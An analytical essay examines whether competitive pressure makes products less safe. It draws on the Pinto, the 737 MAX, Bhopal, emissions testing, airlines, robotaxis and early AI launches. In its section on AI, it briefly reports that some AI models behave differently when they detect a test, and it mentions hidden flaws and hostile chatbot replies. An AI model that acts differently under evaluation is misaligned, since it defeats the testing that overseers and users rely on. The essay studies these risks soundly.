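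In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, survived but was severely and permanently disfigured. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the result. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in June 1978, shortly before federal regulators were due to order a recall. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in another Pinto.

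### The memo and the number of deaths

The most famous piece of evidence against Ford is a memo in which its staff set a price on human life. They compared the cost of a device to reduce fuel leaks with the value of the harm it would prevent each year:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
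| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the device** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Dowie presented the memo as Ford's reason for not changing the Pinto's design. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed this reading in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's safety engineers wrote the memo in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, as part of an objection to a proposed rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's output from all manufacturers, and the $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death costs society, rounded down. The calculation did not include what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits.

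Schwartz is clearly right about the purpose of the memo. Its date alone rules it out as the reason for the tank, which Ford had been building since 1970. But Mother Jones was right to attack the memo's arithmetic. Ford assumed that fires injure as many people as they kill, whereas a burn specialist told the magazine that they injure about ten for every one they kill. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefits come to about $158 million, which exceeds the cost of the device. The magazine also objected that a rubber tank lining would have cost only $5.08 per car. This matters less, because the total would still have been $63.5 million, more than Ford's figure for the benefits.

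The Grimshaw trial included stronger evidence against Ford than the famous memo. In a 1971 report, Ford engineers recommended delaying fuel-tank protection on all the company's cars from 1974 to 1976, which would save $20.9 million. This report concerned Ford's own money and cars, including the Pinto. People usually cite the wrong memo, but Ford did weigh a cheap improvement against its cost and decide to wait.

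The number of deaths is also in dispute. Mother Jones gave a conservative estimate of 500 and said it was possibly as high as 900. NHTSA counted 27 deaths from 1970 to the middle of 1977 in rear-end crashes where a Pinto caught fire, and did not establish how many of those people would have survived without the fire. The national reporting system for fatal crashes only started in 1975, so the regulator may have missed some earlier deaths, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds.

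Comparisons with other cars give a mixed picture. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a study of legal and moral blame, reproduces Schwartz's main figures:

- Each year, 7.0 of every million Pintos were in a fatal accident with a fire. The rate was 7.3 for small cars as a group and 6.8 for all vehicles.
- In rear-end collisions with a fire, the Pinto's death rate from 1975 to 1980 was about 22% higher than that of other small cars.
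- Counting deaths from all causes, the Pinto was 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. The Volkswagen Beetle was well above the average.

The second figure is the relevant one for the fuel tank, but it is also the least certain. The comparison group included the Beetle, which had its tank in the front, so the group looks safer in rear-end collisions than a typical small car was. On the other hand, the Pinto figure included cars built from 1977, which had better protection, so it makes the Pinto look safer than the cars Ford sold in 1972. Schwartz concluded that the Pinto was somewhat worse than its class in rear-end fires and that a jury could reasonably hold Ford liable, but that "firetrap" was the wrong word. That seems a fair reading of the numbers.

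Even the regulator's finding of a defect was partly a result of the publicity. *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) describes how NHTSA tested the car after Dowie's article. Instead of the standard moving barrier, its engineers used a large car with weights in its nose, so that it would slide under the Pinto and hit the gas tank. They filled the tank with gasoline and left the headlights on as a source of ignition. Most small cars of the time would have failed at the test speed. When an interviewer later raised this with one of the NHTSA engineers, the engineer compared it to shoplifting and said that having friends who get away with it is no excuse.

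### What competition explains about the Pinto

Competition explains why Ford built the car and why it hurried. The hurry also plausibly explains why Ford didn't fix the tank before the launch, since the test results came back after the company had paid for the tools. An anonymous Ford engineer told Mother Jones that anyone who had taken the problem to Iacocca would have lost their job, and that Iacocca usually responded to anything that meant delay by sending people back to work. A single anonymous account is weak evidence, but this one fits the schedule.

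Other firms in the same market did better. Dowie's article quotes a former NASA safety chief who could name more than 40 European and Japanese models of similar price and weight with safer tank positions. General Motors released its Chevrolet Vega a day before the Pinto, for the same buyers. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the Vega passed tests for fuel leakage in rear-end collisions that the Pinto failed, though the two cars had the same rate of fatal accidents with fire, so passing the tests may have made little difference on the road. The rivals' designs suggest that competition alone did not force Ford to use a weak tank, since those firms faced it too.

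Engineering also partly explains where Ford put the tank. Schwartz cited documents suggesting that Ford first planned to put it over the axle but gave this up because it did not work with a hatchback. Trunk space was also a selling point, and another Ford engineer told Dowie that with the tank over the axle, the trunk would have held only one set of golf clubs. The pressure to offer more trunk space also came from competition, but over features, and a longer schedule would not have relieved it.

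The rush to market explains least about what Ford did after the launch. Ford tested the rubber lining in December 1970 and January 1971, when the Pinto was already on sale, and it worked both times. Yet Ford didn't fit the one-dollar plastic shield until 1977. Pressure to keep the price down may explain the delay, since Dowie's engineer said that $25 of extra cost could put a car out of the market. But the lining would have added only $5 to the cost of a $2,000 car, or a quarter of one percent.

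Ford lobbied for eight years against a rule that would have made every carmaker spend the money, so rivals' prices were not the whole problem. A common standard would have hurt Ford more than some of its rivals, because the Pinto needed more work than the Vega. Higher prices might also have reduced sales for the whole industry, which would have given Ford a reason to oppose the rule even as a monopolist.

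Competition may also have cost lives by giving buyers cheap small cars, which protect people badly. By the late 1970s, people in subcompacts were dying at about twice the rate of people in full-sized cars, according to safety experts cited by Schwartz. If competition did harm in this way, buyers chose at least some of that harm themselves.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

The link between competition and haste is easier to see in Boeing's case. In December 2010 Airbus, its only serious competitor in large airliners, launched the A320neo, a rival to the 737. It was an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken much longer to develop. Then in July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing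 had not yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, the following month. No document in the Pinto case shows a competitor's move changing Ford's plans so directly.

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher up. In some maneuvers this tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that turned the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

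Boeing's engineers first designed MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, for rare high-speed maneuvers. It acted only if the angle of attack was high and the aircraft was pulling strong g-forces, and it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 they extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly close to the ground.

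Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from an investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the committee's Democratic majority staff in September 2020, describes heavy schedule pressure, including countdown clocks in meeting rooms. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf, 39% reported undue pressure.

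Their most telling evidence concerns training. Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted pilots to move to the new model after a short computer course, with no simulator time. Boeing made this a design goal and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required simulator training. In 2013, according to meeting minutes that the committee obtained, Boeing employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training, and decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the software far more powerful.

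Boeing had several warnings. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2017, after deliveries had started, Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix this in a 2020 software update.

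### The two crashes and the criminal case

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's sensors by about 21 degrees, and the software forced the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and in the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months.

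Indonesian investigators blamed the design of MCAS and its reliance on one sensor, but they also listed faults that weren't Boeing's. The sensor had been miscalibrated, and the airline had failed to ground the aircraft after it had the same problem the day before. On that earlier flight, the crew had switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Ethiopian investigators blamed the second crash on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the software had played a central part but objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about how the crew had handled the aircraft. Boeing had made a similar argument after the first crash, when it told airlines that an existing procedure would deal with the problem. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, as that procedure required, but by then they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand.

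US prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA officials who decide on pilot training. The company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and the government agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. In 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor in Texas rejected the deal. In May 2025 the two sides replaced it with an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, though he made clear that he disagreed with the decision. Families of the victims asked an appeals court to revive the case. The only individual charged, the former chief technical pilot, was acquitted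 in 2022.

### What competition explains about the 737 MAX

Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably not have launched a re-engined 737 in the summer of 2011. It is less clear that hurry produced the fatal design. Boeing delivered the first MAX in May 2017, nearly six years after the board's approval and a few months earlier than it had originally promised. The simulator session, the discussion about how to describe MCAS and the email about the sensor took place between 2012 and 2015, so Boeing had time to act on each of them.

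The promise about training fits the facts better. The aircraft already had two sensors, so using both would not have required new hardware. But a more elaborate system, with more alerts and a longer manual, would have made the FAA more likely to require simulator training. The promise mattered because airlines could switch to Airbus, and an airline whose pilots had to spend days in a simulator anyway would have had less reason to stay with the 737. A monopolist would also have had a reason to limit training, since airlines will pay more for an aircraft that is cheap to introduce, but it would not have had customers threatening to leave.

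Airbus faced the same rivalry and put similar engines on the A320 without comparable trouble. It was partly lucky, because the A320 stands higher off the ground and had room for larger engines. Boeing was trying to match it with a design from the 1960s. Something similar happens in Armstrong's model, where a team makes up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

Boeing's losses are harder to fit into the early-release argument. The grounding cost the company more than $20 billion, far more than simulator training would have, so much of the damage from the crashes eventually fell on the firm that caused it. Its managers seem to have believed that the aircraft was safe enough. Competition may have made that belief convenient, and it gave employees a reason not to examine it closely, but this is a different failure from knowingly giving up safety to release the aircraft sooner.

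### A failing plant in Bhopal

The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, and the American company Union Carbide owned just over half of it. It made a pesticide called Sevin from methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005), the company made this chemical on the site because competition in the industry pushed it to produce its own ingredients, which was the more dangerous way to make pesticide.

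Crop failures then left Indian farmers in debt and with little to spend on pesticides, and by 1984 the plant was working at about a quarter of its capacity. In July the company told local managers to close it and prepare it for sale. No buyer came forward, so the company planned to dismantle the main units and ship them abroad. Meanwhile, the plant kept running with fewer and less experienced staff. Managers had roughly halved the crew of the methyl isocyanate unit since 1980.

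On the night of December 2, water got into a tank that held about 40 tons of the chemical. The plant had several defenses against what followed, and most were out of service:

- A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank near 0°C, which would have slowed the reaction. Managers had shut it down months earlier, and workers had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant.
- The vent-gas scrubber, which neutralizes escaping gas with caustic soda, had been on standby for several weeks.
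- The flare tower, which burns off gas, was waiting for a replacement pipe.

Soon after midnight a safety valve opened, and the gas drifted over the crowded neighborhoods next to the plant while people slept.

Union Carbide had some warning of the danger. Engineers from the United States inspected the Bhopal plant in 1982 and reported serious hazards, including a possible toxic release, although the Indian company later said it had dealt with most of them. In September 1984 an internal report on Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia, which stored the same chemical, described how a runaway reaction could occur in a tank, but nobody passed the report on to Bhopal.

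There is still no agreed death toll. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and the Indian government later used 5,295 in its compensation claims. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 over the following two decades. Hurried burials and cremations made the early counts less reliable, while the higher totals depend on how many later illnesses one attributes to the gas. In 2006 the government put the number of injuries at 558,125, most of them temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues summarize the toll as thousands dead and up to half a million injured, which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

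Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement with the Indian government. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of the Indian company of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement to increase the payment.

### The sabotage claim

Union Carbide has long maintained that someone put the water into the tank deliberately. Ashok Kalelkar, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, made the case in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988), a paper based on an inquiry Union Carbide paid for. Kalelkar argued that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place. Witnesses reported that the next morning the gauge was missing and a hose was nearby. Kalelkar also found signs that employees had altered the plant's logs.

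The rival explanation is that workers were washing out pipes that evening without inserting a metal disk to seal off the section they were cleaning, and water ran through connected pipes into the tank. T. R. Chouhan, a former operator at the plant, defended this account in *Bhopal: The Inside Story* (1994). Kalelkar replied that the water would have had to rise about ten feet and pass through closed valves, and that one of the connecting pipes was dry when investigators opened it two months later. Supporters of the washing theory answer that some of the valves leaked. Union Carbide has never proved its claim against any worker in court.

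The physical evidence is inconclusive, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on whether there was sabotage. Sabotage could explain how the water got in, but not why a plant that was barely producing stored 40 tons of the chemical, or why the refrigeration was off.

The managers have a better defense when it comes to the scrubber and the flare, which were probably too small for such a large and rapid release, even in working order. If so, the original design did more harm there than the cost cuts of 1984. This defense doesn't apply to the refrigeration, which would have given the operators more time.

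Hendrycks and colleagues write that people often attribute the cost-cutting at Bhopal to competitive pressure. Bhopal is the weakest of their three cases. Competition may have contributed to the original decision to make the chemical on the site, and rival products took some of Sevin's customers. But drought and debt would also have hurt a monopolist's sales. The plant's owners cut spending because they were about to get rid of it, not because they were rushing a launch or trying to overtake a competitor.

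### Which pressure resembles an AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute all three disasters to one cause, but the pressures behind them differed and would need different remedies. A firm that cuts maintenance because its business is failing needs an owner or inspector who will close the plant. More time or fewer rivals would not have made the Bhopal plant safer. An AI company running out of money might dismiss the people who watch for misuse of its models, which would be dangerous, but the argument about early release concerns companies trying to get ahead.

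A firm can save on unit cost for years without facing a deadline, as Ford did after 1970. AI developers face a similar pressure, because checking each answer a model gives uses computing power. The pressure is stronger when customers compare prices, but even a firm without rivals would feel some of it. Boeing's promise to Southwest was also partly about cost, because it protected the airline from added expense in adopting the aircraft. The promise has a closer parallel in AI, because a developer that expects a new capability to trigger a lengthy review has the same reason as Boeing to describe it as a small change to an old one.

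Of the pressures in these cases, the hurry to match a rival most resembles a race to release AI. Ford bought its tools before it had its test results, and Boeing's board approved the MAX within a few weeks of American's order. An AI company that announces a launch date before it has finished testing a model puts itself in a similar position. It can change software after release far more cheaply than a carmaker can change steel. Boeing could also change its software, and it began work on a correction to MCAS soon after the Lion Air crash, but it let the aircraft keep flying while it did so. The correction still wasn't ready when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four and a half months after the first crash.

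## Whether competition makes products less safe in general

To find out whether competition makes disasters more likely, researchers would have to compare how often they happen at firms with and without competitors, counting the firms that stayed safe as well as cases like the Pinto, the 737 MAX and Bhopal. In a hypothetical example, 3 of every 1,000 companies in fiercely competitive industries might have a deadly accident, compared with 3 of every 100 monopolies. A list of accidents at 1,000 competitive companies would then contain three convincing stories about pressure from a rival, even though those companies were ten times safer than the monopolies.

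### Disasters without commercial rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves provide three contrary cases. The space race had largely faded by the time Challenger launched. At Chernobyl, a state-run plant, a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. In April 1979, a procedural failure and poor maintenance let anthrax spores escape from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people.

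Of the three, Chernobyl best fits "little competitive pressure". NASA had promised frequent shuttle flights and was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to sell launches to satellite companies. The Sverdlovsk laboratory worked on biological weapons for one side in the Cold War. A schedule or a military enemy can therefore rush an organization, and could rush a public AI project too. These organizations also had few customers who could leave and, in the Soviet cases, no victims who could sue. Their accidents show that disasters can happen without competition but, like the corporate cases, don't show whether competition raises the risk.

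### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test. Licensed private garages carry out the test at a price the state sets. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a garage (about two city blocks) raised its pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Since 7% of cars fail, this means that a little more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

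The garages have a reason to be lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular repair customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

Bennett and colleagues found no such increase at garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department, and so have no customers to lose. This suggests that the increase elsewhere wasn't simply due to garages in busy areas seeing cleaner cars. The effect also disappeared for cars built from 2001 on, for which the rules made cheating harder. Mechanics can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets its self-checks, and newer cars could take the test with at most one self-check incomplete, while older cars were allowed two. New garages, which needed customers most, responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

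This is good evidence that competition can corrupt a safety check, although Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. The setting was also unusually favorable to cheating because garages could not compete on price, customers wanted to pass, and other people breathed the pollution.

Evidence from carmakers points both ways. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models, based on real emissions data, in which fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. But cooperation between rivals can lower standards as well as raise them, and German carmakers also caused pollution by agreeing not to compete. Their large diesel cars needed a tank of fluid to neutralize nitrogen oxides, and the companies coordinated to keep the tank small because it took up trunk space. In 2021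 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding on emissions technology.

In theory, having many competitors doesn't always lead to misconduct either. Thanassoulis (2022) shows that a market of many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to newcomers by serving niches, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response.

### Scientists racing to publish

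Structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a closer parallel to a race between AI laboratories. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion of the research.

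They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, and called this its potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (about 60%) more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

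Important proteins may also be harder to work out, which would lower quality even without a race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. In these groups, the link between high potential and low quality was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers expected on a project. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers may differ from what they would do in the laboratory, but they agree with the archive data.

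Of all these studies, this one best supports the claim that a race to be first reduces care. But it measures scientific quality, and a low-quality protein structure rarely hurts anyone. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by redoing the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Redoing the work is a remedy only if the first version does no irreversible damage.

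### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government controlled which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. When it stopped, many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to skimp on maintenance and training. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the evidence from the following decade, including these estimates of a passenger's risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight:

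| Period and airlines | Risk of death per flight |
|---|---|
| 1971–78, all airlines | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1979–86, all airlines | 1 in 7.4 million |
| 1979–86, established airlines | 1 in 11.8 million |
| 1979–86, new airlines | 1 in 870,000 |

Accidents that began with equipment failure, which poor maintenance should make more common, fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and accidents of all kinds fell by 54%. But aviation had been getting safer for decades, and accident rates after 1978 mostly followed the trend of the previous 23 years. Deregulation therefore did no visible harm to safety, but the improvement can't be attributed to it.

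Only 3 of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one, even though their record in the table looks alarming. Most studies that counted all accidents found new airlines no worse than established ones. But the newcomers of the early 1990s had a noticeably worse record, according to Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, a review of why airlines rarely compete on safety.

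Cheaper flights also drew some travelers off the roads, which were more dangerous. Rose doubted a published estimate that this saved about 1,700 lives a year. But even a shift a fifth as large would have saved more than 300 a year, more than the number of US airline passengers who died in any one of the previous ten years.

Airline deregulation is a poor guide to an industry without strong safety rules, because the government stopped controlling fares and routes but kept regulating safety. Its safety rules seem to have reduced deaths. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the rate in 1970–78.

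### Profits, fuel prices and accidents

If competition makes airlines less safe by squeezing their profits, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 by comparing each airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) with its accidents the following year. A rise in the margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and more than 15% fewer fatal ones. The pattern was clearest among small and midsize airlines and may not hold for the largest.

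The evidence for the link is fairly weak, because accidents are so rare that even 30 years of data leave much uncertainty. The link is also to profit, which can fall because of a recession or bad management as well as competition. Rose therefore wrote that the result is not an argument for or against deregulation.

Later studies disagree about the pattern. Savage describes a study of Canadian airlines in which smaller carriers with higher profit margins had more accidents. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports on a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that accidents were least likely when an airline's profits were far above or far below its target. This may be because managers are most tempted to cut costs when a small saving would let them reach the target.

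Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, measured competition directly, comparing monthly US accidents and serious incidents from 1990 to 2014 with how far a few large airlines dominated the market. There were fewer accidents and incidents when the market became more concentrated, consistent with the 2023 argument, but the link was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. A 10% rise in fuel prices was linked to 8% to 9% more accidents and incidents three months later, and this link was statistically significant only at that delay. Neither result is strong, and the clearer one concerns fuel costs, which would also put pressure on a monopolist.

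### How an accident can cost the company

As with Tsoy's travel agencies, competition can make a company safer if accidents cost it money or customers. Savage sets out the basic calculation for an airline. Let *S* be the probability that a flight ends safely, *e*(*S*) the cost of the precautions needed to reach that level, and *D* the amount a crash would cost the airline. Its expected safety cost per flight is

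*e*(*S*) + (1 − *S*)*D*.

The airline saves money by adding any precaution that costs less than the crash losses it can expect to avoid. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a crash by one in a million per flight. If a crash would cost the airline $500 million, the precaution is worth $500 per flight to the airline. If the airline has no insurance and only $100 million to lose, the precaution is worth only $100 per flight.

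Insurance premiums, lawsuits and lost customers all raise *D*. Customers who will pay extra for safety give the airline a reason to make its flights safer still. In theory, airlines could earn more by offering different levels of safety at different prices, but Savage notes that they seldom mention their rivals' safety records, and that mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable records. Passengers may recognize a notoriously dangerous airline, but they can't tell a safe airline from a slightly safer one, so an airline gains little by exceeding the normal standard.

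In the studies that Rose reviewed, an airline's shares fell by about 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal crash with passengers aboard, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 dollars. Airlines at fault also paid about $10 million more for insurance. Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. Under deregulation, an airline that had a crash seems to have lost between 10% and 15% of one month's traffic. Competition may therefore have given passengers more power to punish a dangerous airline, although the estimate of lost traffic comes from only 13 crashes.

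Concern for reputation probably improved safety among the commuter airlines that partnered with Allegheny Airlines, later USAir. Commuter airlines in the 1970s had far more accidents than jet airlines, but those in Allegheny's network had an overall safety record as good as the jets'. Rose cites this as a sign that a carrier's own investment can make a large difference to safety. Allegheny had reason to demand that investment from its partners because it had its own reputation to protect.

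Reputation had much less effect after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989. Early reports pointed to the design of the aircraft's hydraulic system, yet shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell just 0.9% the next day, when the whole market fell 0.7%. About a third of passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it at first, but most of this effect was gone within eight weeks. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the manufacturer lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded the aircraft. Investors at the time may have feared the regulator more than a loss of reputation.

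### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis are a more recent test, in which AI controls a dangerous machine. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

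California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market.

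Waymo kept operating, and in 2025 its researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. They calculated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. A study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo employees helped write both studies, and the results depend on how well the human comparison matches the roads and conditions in which Waymo drives. Cars with low crash rates can also still drive dangerously. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

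Cruise's case shows concealment failing more clearly than it shows competition causing harm. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Waymo faced the same competition and fared much better. The penalty that hurt Cruise most came from a state agency that could take its cars off the road. Two companies, like three disasters, are too few to establish a tendency, but a taxi company probably has unusually strong reasons to be careful, because crashes are visible and easy to count.

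### Which way competition would push AI developers

Competition is more likely to improve safety when buyers can see the danger. A business that uses an AI agent to write software will notice if the agent deletes files, and can switch to a rival. But the business can't easily tell whether the same model would help someone design a pathogen. Even testing may not reveal the danger, because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. If buyers can't tell which model is safer, the safer model's developer may get no reward for the extra work.

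The effect of competition also depends on whether the people harmed are customers. An airline crash kills people who bought tickets, whereas a garage that is lenient on emissions tests pleases its customers and harms their neighbors. AI products can harm both customers and other people. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic system has good reason to complain. But some customers want a model that refuses fewer requests, and if one of those customers used it for a cyberattack, other people would suffer most. Even outside testing could fail in the same way as New York's emissions tests if developers choose and pay their own testers, because a strict tester could lose business to a lenient one.

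The incentive to make products safe weakens further when harm comes long after release. Savage points out that a careless airline may save money for several years before crashes visibly rise. A chatbot that threatens users embarrasses its maker within weeks, but a developer may win the market long before anyone discovers a hidden flaw that matters only once the AI system controls something important. The mistake may also be harder to correct than a rushed protein structure, which scientists can redo, because a developer can't recall a model that others have already copied.

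Finally, the company has to be able to pay for the damage. General Motors could lose $10 billion on Cruise and keep making cars, and an airline's insurers can cover a crash. In Savage's calculation, an AI developer would have a strong reason to prevent ordinary failures of this size. But *D* stops rising once the damage exceeds what the company owns, so a catastrophe that killed a million people might cost the company no more than one that killed ten thousand.

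## How AI developers have treated safety under competition

Garages and airlines show how competition affects care in other trades, but AI developers can be studied directly because they publish safety policies, explain changes to them, and have employees who complain in public. For each decision, one can ask what the company did, what reason it gave, and whether that reason included a rival's conduct. The stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because a company that withdraws a promise looks better if it can blame its competitors.

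### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic before 2024

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a first group of users on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly linked the launch to the company's rivalry with Google, which handled about nine in ten web searches at the time. He told the technology site The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

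Users soon found that Microsoft's chatbot could give hostile replies in long conversations. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said that long sessions could confuse the model, and that the only way to improve such a product was to let people use it.

Microsoft was fixing the flaw after the launch, as Schillace's internal email had recommended. In the email, which the New York Times reported in April 2023, Schillace wrote that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run "just because they got started first". This is the first premise of the argument for early release, and a Microsoft executive was acting on it. Google still handled about nine in ten searches a year later, but a belief like this can make a company rush even if it is false.

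OpenAI changed its structure earlier. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman's 2017 explanation that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the change to the need to keep up with better-funded rivals. In its own announcement, OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. A developer without rivals would also have needed that money to build AGI, but could have raised it more slowly.

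According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft's later investment meant that OpenAI in effect lent itself to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid the money with a profit. Several employees, many of whom worked on safety, had already left in 2021 over "cultural and strategic shifts". The new structure gave investors a claim on OpenAI's income, and so a reason to care about release dates, though none of this shows that OpenAI tested its models less after 2019.

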